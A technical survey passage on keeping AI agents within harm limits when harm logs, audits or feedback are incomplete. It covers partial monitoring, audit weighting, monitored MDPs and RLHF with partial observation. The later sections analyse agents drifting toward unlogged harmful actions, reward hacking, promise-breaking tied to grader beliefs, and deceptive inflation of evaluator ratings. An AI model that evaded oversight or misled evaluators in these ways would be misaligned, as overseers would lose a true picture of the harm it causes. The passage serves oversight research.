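The bound must hold in every kind of situation the agent meets, not just on average over past cases. Suppose a log catches 90% of harms in routine work and none in unfamiliar work, and most past harms occurred in routine work. The measured q might be 0.8. If the agent then moves to unfamiliar work, the log will miss every harm, so a recorded limit of 0.8α won't restrain it.

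### A target that neither side controls

In Blackwell's theory, when the agent sees its payoffs, either it can approach a given closed convex set or the environment can exclude the set, which means keeping the average payoff at least a fixed distance away in the long run. Perchet found that with partial monitoring, neither may be possible. In his example, the agent chooses the row, the environment chooses the column, and the agent gets no signal.

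| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 |

The target is an average payoff between 0 and 1/2. Let p be the share of rounds in which the agent plays T. The average is −(1 − p) against an environment that always plays L, and p against one that always plays R. If p is below 3/4, the first average is below −1/4; otherwise, the second is at least 3/4. Either way, one of the averages is at least 1/4 away from the target, so the agent can't approach it.

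But the environment can't exclude the target either. The agent can alternate between T and B in longer and longer blocks, each so long that earlier rounds hardly affect the average. Because T's payoff is 0 or 1, the average is above zero or very near it at the end of a T block, and it is below zero or very near it at the end of a B block. A single round changes the average only slightly, so the average repeatedly comes close to 0, which is in the target. The agent doesn't know when this happens, because it sees no payoffs.

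Blackwell's half-space test also gives the wrong answer in this game. Every half-space that contains the target includes either all numbers from 0 upwards, which the agent reaches by always playing T, or all numbers from 0 downwards, which it reaches by always playing B. The agent can therefore approach each half-space separately, but it cannot approach the target. A designer who checked an upper limit and a lower limit one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent could satisfy both.

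A limit on harm alone doesn't have this problem, since Perchet shows that every half-space is either approachable or excludable. Undecided cases arise only when there are at least two requirements, such as a limit on harm and a minimum amount of useful work that the agent also can't observe.

### How fast the agent can reach the target

*Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Kwon and Perchet, 2017) gives the best rates possible without further assumptions for target sets with flat sides, such as those defined by several limits. If the distribution of signals doesn't depend on the agent's action, the average can approach the target at a rate of T^(−1/2), as in Blackwell's theorem. For general signals, the rate is T^(−1/3).

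The slower rate comes from exploration. In the running example, the log contains no evidence about Risky from rounds when the agent plays Safe. Suppose the agent picks its action at random in a share γ of rounds to keep learning. This moves its average away from the target by an amount of order γ and leaves an estimation error of order 1/√(γT). The two are of the same order when γ = T^(−1/3). The agent would not need to explore if an outside monitor reported on the danger of Risky in every round, whatever the agent did.

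Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the faster rate and a million at the slower one. An earlier algorithm by Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, with a rate of T^(−1/5), would need ten billion. The constants are also large. With two actions and payoffs of size about 1, the leading term in Kwon and Perchet's general bound is at least roughly 30/T^(1/3), or 0.3 after a million rounds. A controller that only enforces αq₀ has much less excess harm, of order 1/T, but its guarantee does not cover reward.

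These rates apply only to targets that pass Perchet's test. In some games with partial monitoring, no algorithm can bring the usual average regret to zero. Kwon and Perchet describe a weaker benchmark, proposed by Rustichini in 1999, that compares the agent only with what it could have achieved by knowing the distribution of its signals. With the limit on harm in place, a recorded rate of 0.04 and q₀ = 0.2, that benchmark is 0.55 in both the mild and the severe world. In the mild world, an agent can have vanishing regret by this measure and still earn 0.45 per round less than the limit allows.

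### Online conformal prediction with corrupted feedback

A log can also contain false alarms. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse what both kinds of error do to the method from which the caution controller comes, in which the reports concern predicted sets that may miss the true outcome. Let F be the number of false alarms in T rounds and M the number of misses that the reports leave out. The theorem says that the true miss rate differs from the target α by at most

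(B + η)/(ηT) + |F − M|/T + max(αM, (1 − α)F)/T,

where B is the largest possible score that the method compares with its threshold.

The first term is the ordinary error and vanishes as T grows. The second measures the imbalance between the two kinds of error, and more data doesn't remove this imbalance if F or M grows in proportion to T. The third allows for the threshold drifting out of its normal range. In the running example with half the harms unrecorded, M/T is 0.05 and F is 0. The last two terms add up to 0.0525, slightly above the actual excess of 0.05.

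In their experiments on image classification, Wang and colleagues flipped each report with the same probability, and the method became too cautious. The target miss rate was 10%, so there were about nine correct sets for every miss, and false alarms outnumbered hidden misses. If 5% of reports are wrong, for instance, a reported rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate m that solves

0.95m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.10,

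which gives m = 0.056. An agent with a log of this kind would lose reward but stay within its limit. Errors that only hide harm have the opposite effect.

Wang and colleagues propose two repairs, and neither carries over directly to missing harms. One is to ignore reports that can't be true. A set that contains every possible outcome cannot miss, so any reported miss must be a false alarm. In the same way, an agent could ignore a harm reported while it was using a harmless fallback. This would stop false alarms from making the agent ever more cautious, but it wouldn't reveal harms missing from the log.

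The other repair uses probing rounds, in which the method predicts either everything or nothing. The truth is known in advance in these rounds, so comparing it with the reports shows how often they are wrong. The method uses this rate to correct its later updates. If each report is wrong with the same fixed probability, the remaining error goes to zero as both the run and the number of probing rounds grow.

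An empty prediction does little harm, but the equivalent for an agent would be an action certain to do harm. Probing with the fallback alone reveals only false alarms. If the log mislabels harms and non-harms at the same rate, the false-alarm rate is enough to correct for both errors. If its only errors are unrecorded harms, the agent would find no errors in its probing rounds and might wrongly conclude that the log was perfect.

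### When the log is right but the model has not seen the harm

Even when the record is complete, the agent can fail to learn from it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) studies teams of agents that learn a simulator of their environment and do most of their training inside it. The simulator predicts both reward and harm, but the multiplier depends on the harm measured in real episodes.

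In their counterexample, the agent chooses once between a safe action with reward 0 and harm 0 and an unsafe action with reward 1 and harm 1. The limit is 0. The harmful event never occurred in the simulator's training data, so the simulator predicts no harm for either action. For any multiplier λ, the agent's simulated value for the unsafe action is

1 − λ × 0 = 1,

against 0 for the safe one. The agent therefore picks the unsafe action, the real harm exceeds the limit, and λ rises by one step. This repeats forever. The multiplier grows without bound and has no effect, because it multiplies a predicted harm of zero.

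Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the caution controller's telescoping bound also holds for this multiplier. But in the counterexample the multiplier grows by a full step per update, so the bound on the average measured excess is 1, the largest excess possible. The average meets the limit in the long run if the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of updates, but an agent with a blind simulator can't ensure this slower growth.

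This failure is easier to detect than unrecorded harm. The designers can see the measured harm and the rising multiplier, but when the log is incomplete, they see neither. The failure may also end by itself if the simulator continues to train on new real episodes, because the harmful event will enter its data, though this can take a long time if the event is rare.

Less extreme errors were common in practice. Shmueli and Shperberg compared simulated and real harm over 14-step windows in 18 training runs, and the simulator predicted too little harm in 17 of them. It missed about a third of the real harm both in a simulated battle with a zero-casualty limit and in a task with a running robot. If the multiplier followed simulated harm, a shortfall of one third would have the same effect as q = 2/3, and a limit of 0.05 would allow a true rate of 0.075.

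In the battle, a multiplier that followed measured harm led to 2.05 casualties per episode, compared with 2.49 for one that followed simulated harm, at the same win rate. This is only weak evidence of a benefit, because each version had three runs and the standard deviation was about 0.4. Both versions were far above the limit of zero.

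## Recovering a guarantee by paying for observations

The mild and severe worlds produce the same log, but a reviewer who examines Risky actions closely can tell them apart. Among 50 Risky actions, the reviewer would find on average 2 harmful ones in the mild world and 10 in the severe one. If the designers conclude that the world is severe whenever the reviewer finds at least six harmful actions, they will be wrong in fewer than 2% of mild cases and about 5% of severe ones. Reviews take time and money, so the designers need to know how few are enough and how to choose the actions to review.

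### Random audits

Suppose the designers audit each round with probability p, and an audit always reveals the true harm cₜ. Let Aₜ be 1 if they audit round t and 0 if they don't. They can then estimate the harm in that round as

ĉₜ = Aₜcₜ/p.

With p = 0.02, each harm that an audit finds counts as 50 harms, and every unaudited round counts as zero. The estimate is right on average, because

E[ĉₜ] = p × cₜ/p + (1 − p) × 0 = cₜ.

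Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It works like the earlier correction for a log that records a known share q of harms, except that the designers are sure of p because they chose it.

The variance of ĉₜ is cₜ²(1 − p)/p. If each harm signal is 0 or 1 and the true average over T rounds is h, the average of the estimates has a variance of

h(1 − p)/(pT).

Over 10,000 rounds, p = 0.02 gives about 200 audits. At a true rate of 0.05, the standard error is 0.016, so the designers can hardly tell a rate of 5% from one of 7%. They would expect to find 10 harms at the 5% rate and 14 at the 7% rate. An alarm triggered by 12 or more harms would go off in about 30% of runs at the 5% rate and miss about 26% of runs at the 7% rate. Reducing false alarms and misses to 5% each would take about 1,400 audits.

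Audits that find no harm support a tighter bound. If the true rate of harm is h, the probability that 200 audits all find none is (1 − h)²⁰⁰, which is 5% at h = 0.015. The designers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%. A rate of 1.5% would still mean about 150 harms in 10,000 rounds. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 at the same confidence would require about 30,000 audits, all finding no harm.

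### Choosing what to audit

The choice to audit must not depend on the outcome. Suppose reviewers tend to skip patches that look tedious, and flawed patches are half as likely as good ones to get an audit. If reviewers audit harmful rounds with probability 0.01 but the designers still divide by 0.02, a true rate of 0.05 gives an average estimate of 0.025. If reviewers audit mainly after complaints, the estimate is too high.

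*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability pₜ of auditing each item depend on the item's visible features and on all earlier results. The estimate stays unbiased if the designers divide each audit result by the pₜ they used, and if every item has at least a set minimum chance of being audited. Reviewers may therefore audit tedious items less often, as long as they give more weight to each harm they find there.

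Gao and colleagues also use cheap judgments from language models to get more out of each audit. In its simplest form, their estimate for one round is

mₜ + Aₜ(cₜ − mₜ)/pₜ,

where mₜ is a forecast of the harm. The average of this is mₜ + (cₜ − mₜ) = cₜ, so a bad forecast does not bias the result. A good one reduces the variance, because the large weight 1/pₜ now multiplies only the forecast's error.

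The best audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, given what is visible before the audit. Suppose 10% of patches touch security code and do harm with probability 0.32, while the rest do harm with probability 0.02, for an overall rate of 0.05. With 200 audits, the designers should check 5.4% of the security patches and 1.6% of the others. If their forecasts are accurate, the standard error is 0.012, compared with 0.016 for 200 uniform audits without forecasts. Uniform audits would need about 330 checks to match that precision.

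In practice the designers don't know these standard deviations and have to estimate them from earlier audits. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels to narrow its interval to a width of 0.10, and the strongest competitor needed about 1,100. Gao and colleagues' 95% guarantee covers all times at once, so the designers can check the interval after every audit and stop when it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee when used this way.

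*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) points out that very low audit probabilities make the weights large and the corrections unstable. If the designers audit a group of actions with probability 0.001, a single harm found in that group counts as 1,000 harms. Over 10,000 rounds, it adds 0.1 to the estimated average, which is twice the limit.

### A caution controller that sees only some rounds

Audits can also drive the caution controller directly. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, study prediction sets when feedback arrives in round t with a known probability pₜ. Applied to harm, the simplest rule of this kind is

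λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + ηAₜ(cₜ − α)/pₜ.

Without feedback, λ stays where it is. On average the update equals the original one, so the telescoping proof goes through for expected harm. Only the ceiling changes, since one observed harm can now raise λ by almost η/p. In the running example, with η = 0.1 and p = 0.02, expected average harm is at most

α + (10 + 1/p)/T = 0.05 + 60/T,

or 0.056 after 10,000 rounds. This limits true harm, however little of it the ordinary log contains.

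The 200 audits can keep expected harm at 5.6%, even though they can't distinguish 5% from 7%, because the bound applies to the average over many runs. In a single run, the agent plays Risky until an audit catches a harm, then plays Safe for a long time. The Risky period lasts 250 rounds and causes 50 harms on average. A run's average harm after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so runs above 6.5% are not unusual.

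The bound depends on the smallest pₜ, so one kind of situation that rarely produces feedback can weaken it for the whole run. Wang and colleagues tested their method on locating devices in three buildings, where feedback arrived with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The miss rate still converged to its 10% target over 2,400 rounds. The method assumes that, given the past, whether feedback arrives is independent of that round's outcome. If harmful rounds were less likely to produce feedback, dividing by pₜ would leave a permanent bias, as it does for audits.

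### Querying instead of predicting

So far, an audit could examine an action the agent had already taken. A safety monitor for a language model may never get such an audit. A small classifier handles most prompts by itself and passes a few to a person or a stronger model, and only those few get a correct label. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. In each round, the learner either issues a prediction set, which is a list of possible labels, or queries the true label. It never finds out whether a set it issued contained the true label.

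The learner controls its caution with a threshold m, which it picks from a finite list M of values between 0 and 1. The set contains every label whose estimated probability is within m of the most likely label's, so m = 0 gives only the most likely label (barring ties) and m = 1 gives all of them.

This is a partial-monitoring game. The learner's actions are the thresholds in M and the query. The environment's hidden choice amounts to the smallest threshold in M that would have included the true label. A query reveals this threshold and earns nothing, while every other action returns a blank. A threshold m earns

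R(m) = 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the true label, and 0 otherwise.

The designers choose β, the reward for a set that lists everything. Tighter sets receive a higher reward if they succeed. One query shows the reward every threshold would have received in that round, because all thresholds at or above the revealed one succeed and the others fail.

The algorithm keeps a score Z(m) for each threshold, starting at 0, and repeats two steps:

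1. With probability ε, it queries the label and adds 1 − (1 − R(m))/ε to each score.
2. Otherwise, it draws a threshold with probability proportional to exp(ηZ(m)), issues the set and adds 1 to every score.

A score therefore rises on average by

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × [1 − (1 − R(m))/ε] = R(m),

so Z(m) is an unbiased estimate of the total reward that threshold m would have earned. This is the audit estimate again, applied to the lost reward 1 − R(m).

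### Regret of order T^(2/3)

Skalse and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed threshold in hindsight. They prove that its expected regret is at most

ln|M|/η + εT + ηT/ε,

where |M| is the number of thresholds. The term εT is the reward lost to queries, and ηT/ε reflects the noise in the estimates, which grows as queries become rarer. The remaining term is the price of starting with no preference among the thresholds. With ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3)·√(ln|M|), the bound becomes

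T^(2/3)·(2√(ln|M|) + 1).

Over a million rounds, the learner queries about 10,000 times, or 1% of the time. With six thresholds, its regret is at most 0.037 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, it queries 4.6% of the time, and the regret bound is 0.17 per round.

This is the same per-round rate, T^(−1/3), as for approachability with general signals, and it comes from the same tradeoff between the loss from exploring and the remaining estimation error.

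No algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case unless β = 1, in which case listing everything is always optimal. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues use a classification by Lattimore and Szepesvári, under which the best possible regret in a partial-monitoring game stays bounded or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. Regret of √T is possible when good actions provide enough information to choose between them. Here only the query is informative, and it is never the best action, so √T is not achievable. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) shows the same trade-off in bandit problems where the learner pays for each observation. Using the input and history to decide when to query may help on easy data, but Skalse and colleagues prove that it does not improve the worst case.

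### From coverage to harm

The regret bound also limits how often the sets fail. A learner that always listed every label would earn β per round, so the best fixed threshold earns at least β, and the learner earns at least β minus its regret per round. It earns nothing for a miss or a query and at most 1 for a success. Its coverage, the share of all rounds in which it issues a set containing the true label, is therefore at least

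β − regret/T.

Now count a missed label as a harm and a query as harmless. The expected share of rounds with harm is then at most

1 − β + 2√(ln|M|)/T^(1/3).

With six thresholds and a million rounds, the last term is 0.027, so the designers can enforce a limit of 0.05 by setting β = 0.977. In runs shorter than about 150,000 rounds, even β = 1 doesn't bring this bound down to 0.05. The high-probability version is looser. After a million rounds, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that coverage is at most 0.12 below β.

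Applying the result to an agent requires care. A prompt has a true label whether or not the classifier predicts it, but when a person takes over a coding task, nobody learns whether the patch the agent would have submitted was harmful unless the person also reviews it. The theorem also requires that the sequence of inputs and labels not depend on the learner's choices, and an agent that steers towards unaudited actions breaks this condition.

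### Rewritten safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithm on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labeled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier only on ordinary prompts, then ran it on prompts worded to disguise the request, as people might do to evade a safeguard. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on disguised ones.

The learner made queries on about 5.4% of the 6,404 rewritten prompts. The table gives results for β = 0.75, averaged over ten runs, with coverage guarantees from the formula above.

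| Thresholds to choose from | Coverage | Guaranteed coverage | Missed labels | Average set size (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 54% | 17% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 72.1% | 48% | 22.5% | 2.99 |

The results were much better than the guarantee, but a miss rate of 17% is far above a limit such as 5%. The learner also had to list about six categories at a time to keep the rate that low. A standard controller that saw every label produced smaller sets with similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues call the gap surprisingly small, given that their learner saw about one label in twenty.

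### Late reports and limited capacity

A correct record may arrive late, and someone has to track the case until it does. A hospital, for example, can follow only a limited number of patients at once. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, assume that each outcome arrives up to d rounds late and that the learner can track at most K cases at a time. If the learner stops tracking a case before its outcome arrives, it never observes that outcome.

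When delays can be arbitrary, the best rule that Wang and Simeone find is to pick each case with a fixed probability, follow it for up to d rounds, and ignore the rest. The controller then divides each outcome it receives by that probability. A higher probability brings in more outcomes but also fills the K places more often, and a case that arrives when all places are full is lost without any correction. With the best probability, the gap between the expected average and the target is at most of order

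(d/T)^(K/(K+1)),

compared with d/T if the learner can follow everything. For a million rounds and d = 100, the bound is about 0.064 with one place and 0.0016 with nine. A capacity of about ln(T/d), here 9.2, is enough to match the order of the unlimited rate, although up to 101 cases may be pending at once.

The method doesn't use capacity on cases whose outcome is certain, such as when a set lists every label. An agent with a harmless fallback can save audits in the same way. In the running example, the controller can lower λ by 0.005 after every Safe round without an audit, so the designers need to audit only Risky rounds. If 25% of rounds are Risky and p = 0.02, that takes about 50 audits per 10,000 rounds instead of 200.

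A guarantee is possible even when whether a label is missing depends on the outcome, if the learner can tell what a missing label means. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, study a learner that sees the true label only when its prediction set contains it. Because a missing label always means a miss, the learner can still control its miss rate. A learner cannot infer harms this way from a log that leaves them out.

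| Setting | Why a record is missing | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits and intermittent feedback | Chance, unrelated to the outcome given the past | The probability of feedback in each round |
| Queries instead of predictions | The learner chose at random not to query | Data that do not react to the learner |
| Limited tracking, arbitrary delays | The learner did not pick the case, or had no room for it | The longest possible delay |
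| Limited tracking, random delays | The same, or the outcome took too long | The distribution of delays, which must be unrelated to outcomes |
| Labels shown only after a success | The prediction set missed the label | Certainty that a blank means a miss |

### Delayed truth and labels for whole runs

Some harms come to light on their own, for example when a security hole leads to a break-in. A bounded delay in discovering them does not change the long-run rate, but it can make the guarantee useless in practice. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches a day and each harm comes to light within two years, so reports are up to 73,000 rounds late. The controller's bound on total excess harm then grows by 73,000. This added term falls to 0.01 per patch only after 7.3 million patches, or 200 years.

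Late outcomes are more useful for measuring how much harm the log missed in the past. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses outcomes such as whether a patient had a medical event within two years, and describes its correction as retrospective, not as real-time adaptation. An estimate of q from old cases can help set a limit for new ones if the recording rate has not changed. This estimate also omits harms that are never discovered.

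Reviewers may also find it easier to judge a whole run than each action in it. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, train a model on labels that state only whether a run, or the first part of one, stayed within acceptable bounds. They assume that later behaviour can't undo a violation. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened somewhere in between. Their model predicts the probability that no violation has occurred yet as a product,

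P̂(no violation by step t) = f₀ × f₁ × … × fₜ,

where each factor is between 0 and 1. A factor well below 1 marks a step that makes a violation much more likely. The agent then learns to keep the predicted share of acceptable runs above a target, 90% in most of the experiments.

Across 12 simulated control tasks, the method learned policies that met limits it was never given. Low and colleagues stress that the factors stand in for the hidden costs but do not recover them, so a designer can't add them up to get a rate of harm per action. The method also selects runs for labeling where the model's predictions are most uncertain. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the share of rejected runs among those labeled is a biased estimate of the overall share. An unbiased estimate would require a random sample of runs, or known selection probabilities to divide by.

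### Auditors who miss harm

Every calculation so far assumes that audits are always correct. If auditors catch only a share s of the harms they examine, and raise no false alarms, s has the same effect as the recording rate q of an incomplete log. A controller that holds the audited rate at α then allows a true rate of α/s, even if the auditors check every round.

False alarms can hide the problem by offsetting missed harms, as in the bound for corrupted feedback from Wang and colleagues. At a true rate of 5%, an auditor who misses one harm in five would still report the right rate if about 1% of harmless actions set off false alarms. The two errors would no longer cancel out once the true rate changed.

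Automated auditors can miss most of the harm. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders with a full human review. In one batch, the checks caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In another, they passed all 100 conversations, although people found 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the judge's scores, so better AI judgment alone would not have fixed the problem.

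If designers know s, they can divide the audited rate by it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this correction fails when the checks report no defects, because zero divided by any s is zero. If the designers know only that s is at least s₀, they can run the controller with a limit of αs₀ on the audited rate, as with an incomplete log.

Estimating s requires a better auditor to recheck a random sample, and the second auditor's accuracy limits the accuracy of the estimate. For example, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives guarantees for expert audits that hold at any stopping time, but these guarantees assume the experts' verdicts are correct, and the paper notes that experts can be wrong. If neither auditor can recognise a certain kind of harm, both counts omit it and the estimate of s is too high.

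## Agents whose actions affect what the overseer sees

An incomplete log is more dangerous if some actions leave fewer records than others, because a limit on recorded harm can then push the agent towards actions that leave no record.

We can add a third action, Unseen, to the running example. Like Risky, it earns 1 and causes harm with probability 0.2, but the log records none of its harms, while it records all harms from Risky and Safe. If a missing record counts as zero harm, a multiplier method assigns Risky a value of 1 − 0.2λ and Unseen a value of 1, so it favors Unseen whenever λ is positive. With the partial policy steps described earlier, λ = 3 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies the odds of Unseen against Risky by exp(0.06), which doubles them about every 12 updates. The best policy under the limit on recorded harm is to play Unseen in every round, which earns 1 with a recorded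 harm of 0 and a true harm of 0.20.

The update makes an action more likely if it has earned reward without a penalty. The agent doesn't have to intend to conceal anything, or know that Unseen does harm or even that there is a log.

A limit on recorded harm can even increase true harm. Suppose Unseen earned only 0.9 and caused harm with probability 0.4. Without a limit, the agent would always play Risky, and the true harm rate would be 0.20. With the limit, its best policy would be to play Risky 25% of the time and Unseen 75% of the time, which would lower recorded harm to 0.05 but raise true harm to 0.35.

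### What a missing record counts as

Designers can choose a different value for missing records. The table again uses the first version of Unseen, which has a reward of 1 and a harm rate of 0.2.

| A missing record counts as | Best policy | Recorded harm | True harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always Unseen | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | Unseen 50%, Safe 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | Unseen and Risky 25% together, Safe 75% | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
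| 1 (the worst case) | Risky 25%, Safe 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

In the worst-case row, Unseen looks five times as harmful as Risky for the same reward, so it is never worth playing. Any harm value above 0.2 for Unseen has this effect.

To use any of these values, designers have to know which records are missing. The coding agent's undetected flaws show up as zeros, so designers would first have to identify the kinds of patch whose harms the tests can't detect.

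### Effort that the evaluation does not measure

Economists have long known a similar effect in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply their model to AI agents. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A share s of the agent's priorities comes from the evaluation and the rest from what the designers really want. If w is a dimension's true weight and r its weight in the evaluation, the agent gives it a weight of

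s·r + (1 − s)·w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − s)·w if not.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent then never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designers would want, and typically puts in less. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them with the correct weight, s is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension and 20% into the uncovered one, instead of splitting it evenly.

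They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. If every pair adds one dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Designers who can check five dimensions per tool cover 91% in the first case and 10% in the second. (This counts every dimension equally, and many interactions may hardly matter.)

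Most of the conclusion follows from the theorem's assumption that s is positive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives evidence that training can increase the influence of the evaluation on a model's behavior. The experimenters gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Early in reinforcement learning, the model broke an explicit promise in 24% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and in 40% when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. At a later checkpoint the gap was much larger, and the model broke the promise in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

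### Monitored Markov decision processes

In a monitored MDP, the agent can influence whether it sees its rewards. The environment and the monitor each have a state, and the agent chooses an action for each in every round. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that an action can affect the visibility of rewards immediately or much later. For example, an agent may see its rewards only after it presses a button, or only in rooms with sensors. The monitor may hide a reward but never shows a false one.

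An agent that can eventually observe every reward can learn an optimal policy. If some reward is never visible, many reward functions fit everything the agent could ever see, just as the mild and severe worlds fit the same log. The usual goal is then a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every never-visible reward has its lowest possible value. For harm, this corresponds to counting a missing record as 1.

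The agent can't tell at first whether a reward is never visible or only rarely visible. If it is optimistic about unseen rewards, it may pursue them forever. If it is pessimistic from the start, it may give up on rewards it could have seen. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore uses two kinds of episodes:

- In "optimize" episodes, the agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to its reward estimates, but assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never seen.
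- In "observe" episodes, it looks for feedback it has never received. After n failed attempts with an action, it puts the chance of seeing the reward at no more than 1 − exp(−b/n), where b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, this is 26% after ten attempts and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops trying.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal in all but about

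S·A·H/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here S and A are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, γ is the discount factor, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time therefore makes the bound 20 times larger than one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues show for bandits that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound itself is too large to be of practical use. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, it is about 400 billion rounds.

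In experiments with hand-tuned settings, the algorithm beat the best earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In one grid, some cells had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid these cells, while the earlier one kept visiting them. When the monitor worked only 5% of the time, the agent still found the minimax-optimal policy, and it needed 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor behaved.

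These results concern reward alone, without a separate limit on harm. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated plant-watering robot that could accept a small penalty to see its reward. When unobserved rewards counted as zero, the robot asked for monitoring all the time, because watering looked worthless without it. Counting unobserved harms as zero would instead draw an agent away from the monitor, because harmful actions would look harmless without it.

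### Human evaluators with a partial view

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, and the agent learns to produce runs they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal analysis of what happens when these people see only part of each run.

In their model, the agent sees the full state throughout a run s, and the evaluator sees only an observation O(s). The evaluator then has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability of each possible run s′ given that observation. If G is the true return of a run (its total reward, including any penalty for harm), the evaluator's rating is

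G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s))·G(s′),

where the sum is over all possible runs s′. The evaluator is more likely to prefer the run with the higher rating. Standard RLHF treats these ratings as true returns. With unlimited data, it therefore maximises J_obs, the policy's average rating, instead of J, its average true return.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its rating exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

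- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the reference policy.
- Overjustification: E⁻ and J are both lower than under the reference policy.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the state fully determines what the evaluator sees. Suppose RLHF produces a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, while a truly optimal policy maximises J but not J_obs. Then, relative to the truly optimal policy, the RLHF policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof uses the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻. The RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher too. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, which means deceptive inflation, a lower E⁻, which means overjustification, or both.

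Suppose each harm in the running example reduces reward by four units. Always Safe is then the best policy, with a true value of 0.4 per round, while Unseen has a true value of 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. If evaluators believe that a round of Unseen does harm with probability b, they rate it at 1 − 4b. Training favours Unseen whenever b is below 0.15. At b = 0, the overestimation error is 0.8 per round.

Overly suspicious evaluators cause the other failure. Suppose Unseen is not available, and evaluators think that Safe does harm with probability 0.1 unless the agent documents what it did, which reduces its reward by 0.1. They rate undocumented Safe rounds at 0 and documented ones at 0.3. Training therefore favours documentation, even though it reduces the true value from 0.4 to 0.3.

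Lang and colleagues define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which does not require intent. They note that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment. Such an evaluator would know that an agent playing Unseen does harm in 20% of rounds, even without seeing any of the harm.

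*RLHS* (2025) separates this problem from a related one, in which people give bad feedback because they mispredict the later consequences of an interaction.

### What modelling the evaluator repairs

If the designers know the evaluator's belief B, they can look for returns that would explain the ratings instead of treating the ratings as returns. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons then determine G up to a constant and an "ambiguity", the set of changes to G that would leave every comparison the same. For instance, if a harmful and a harmless outcome always look identical, the designers can learn only an average of their values from the ratings.

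In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that accounted for B found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained in that test. Small errors in the assumed B cause only small errors in G when there is no ambiguity. If there is some, a return function that fits all the feedback can lead to an even worse policy than standard RLHF does.

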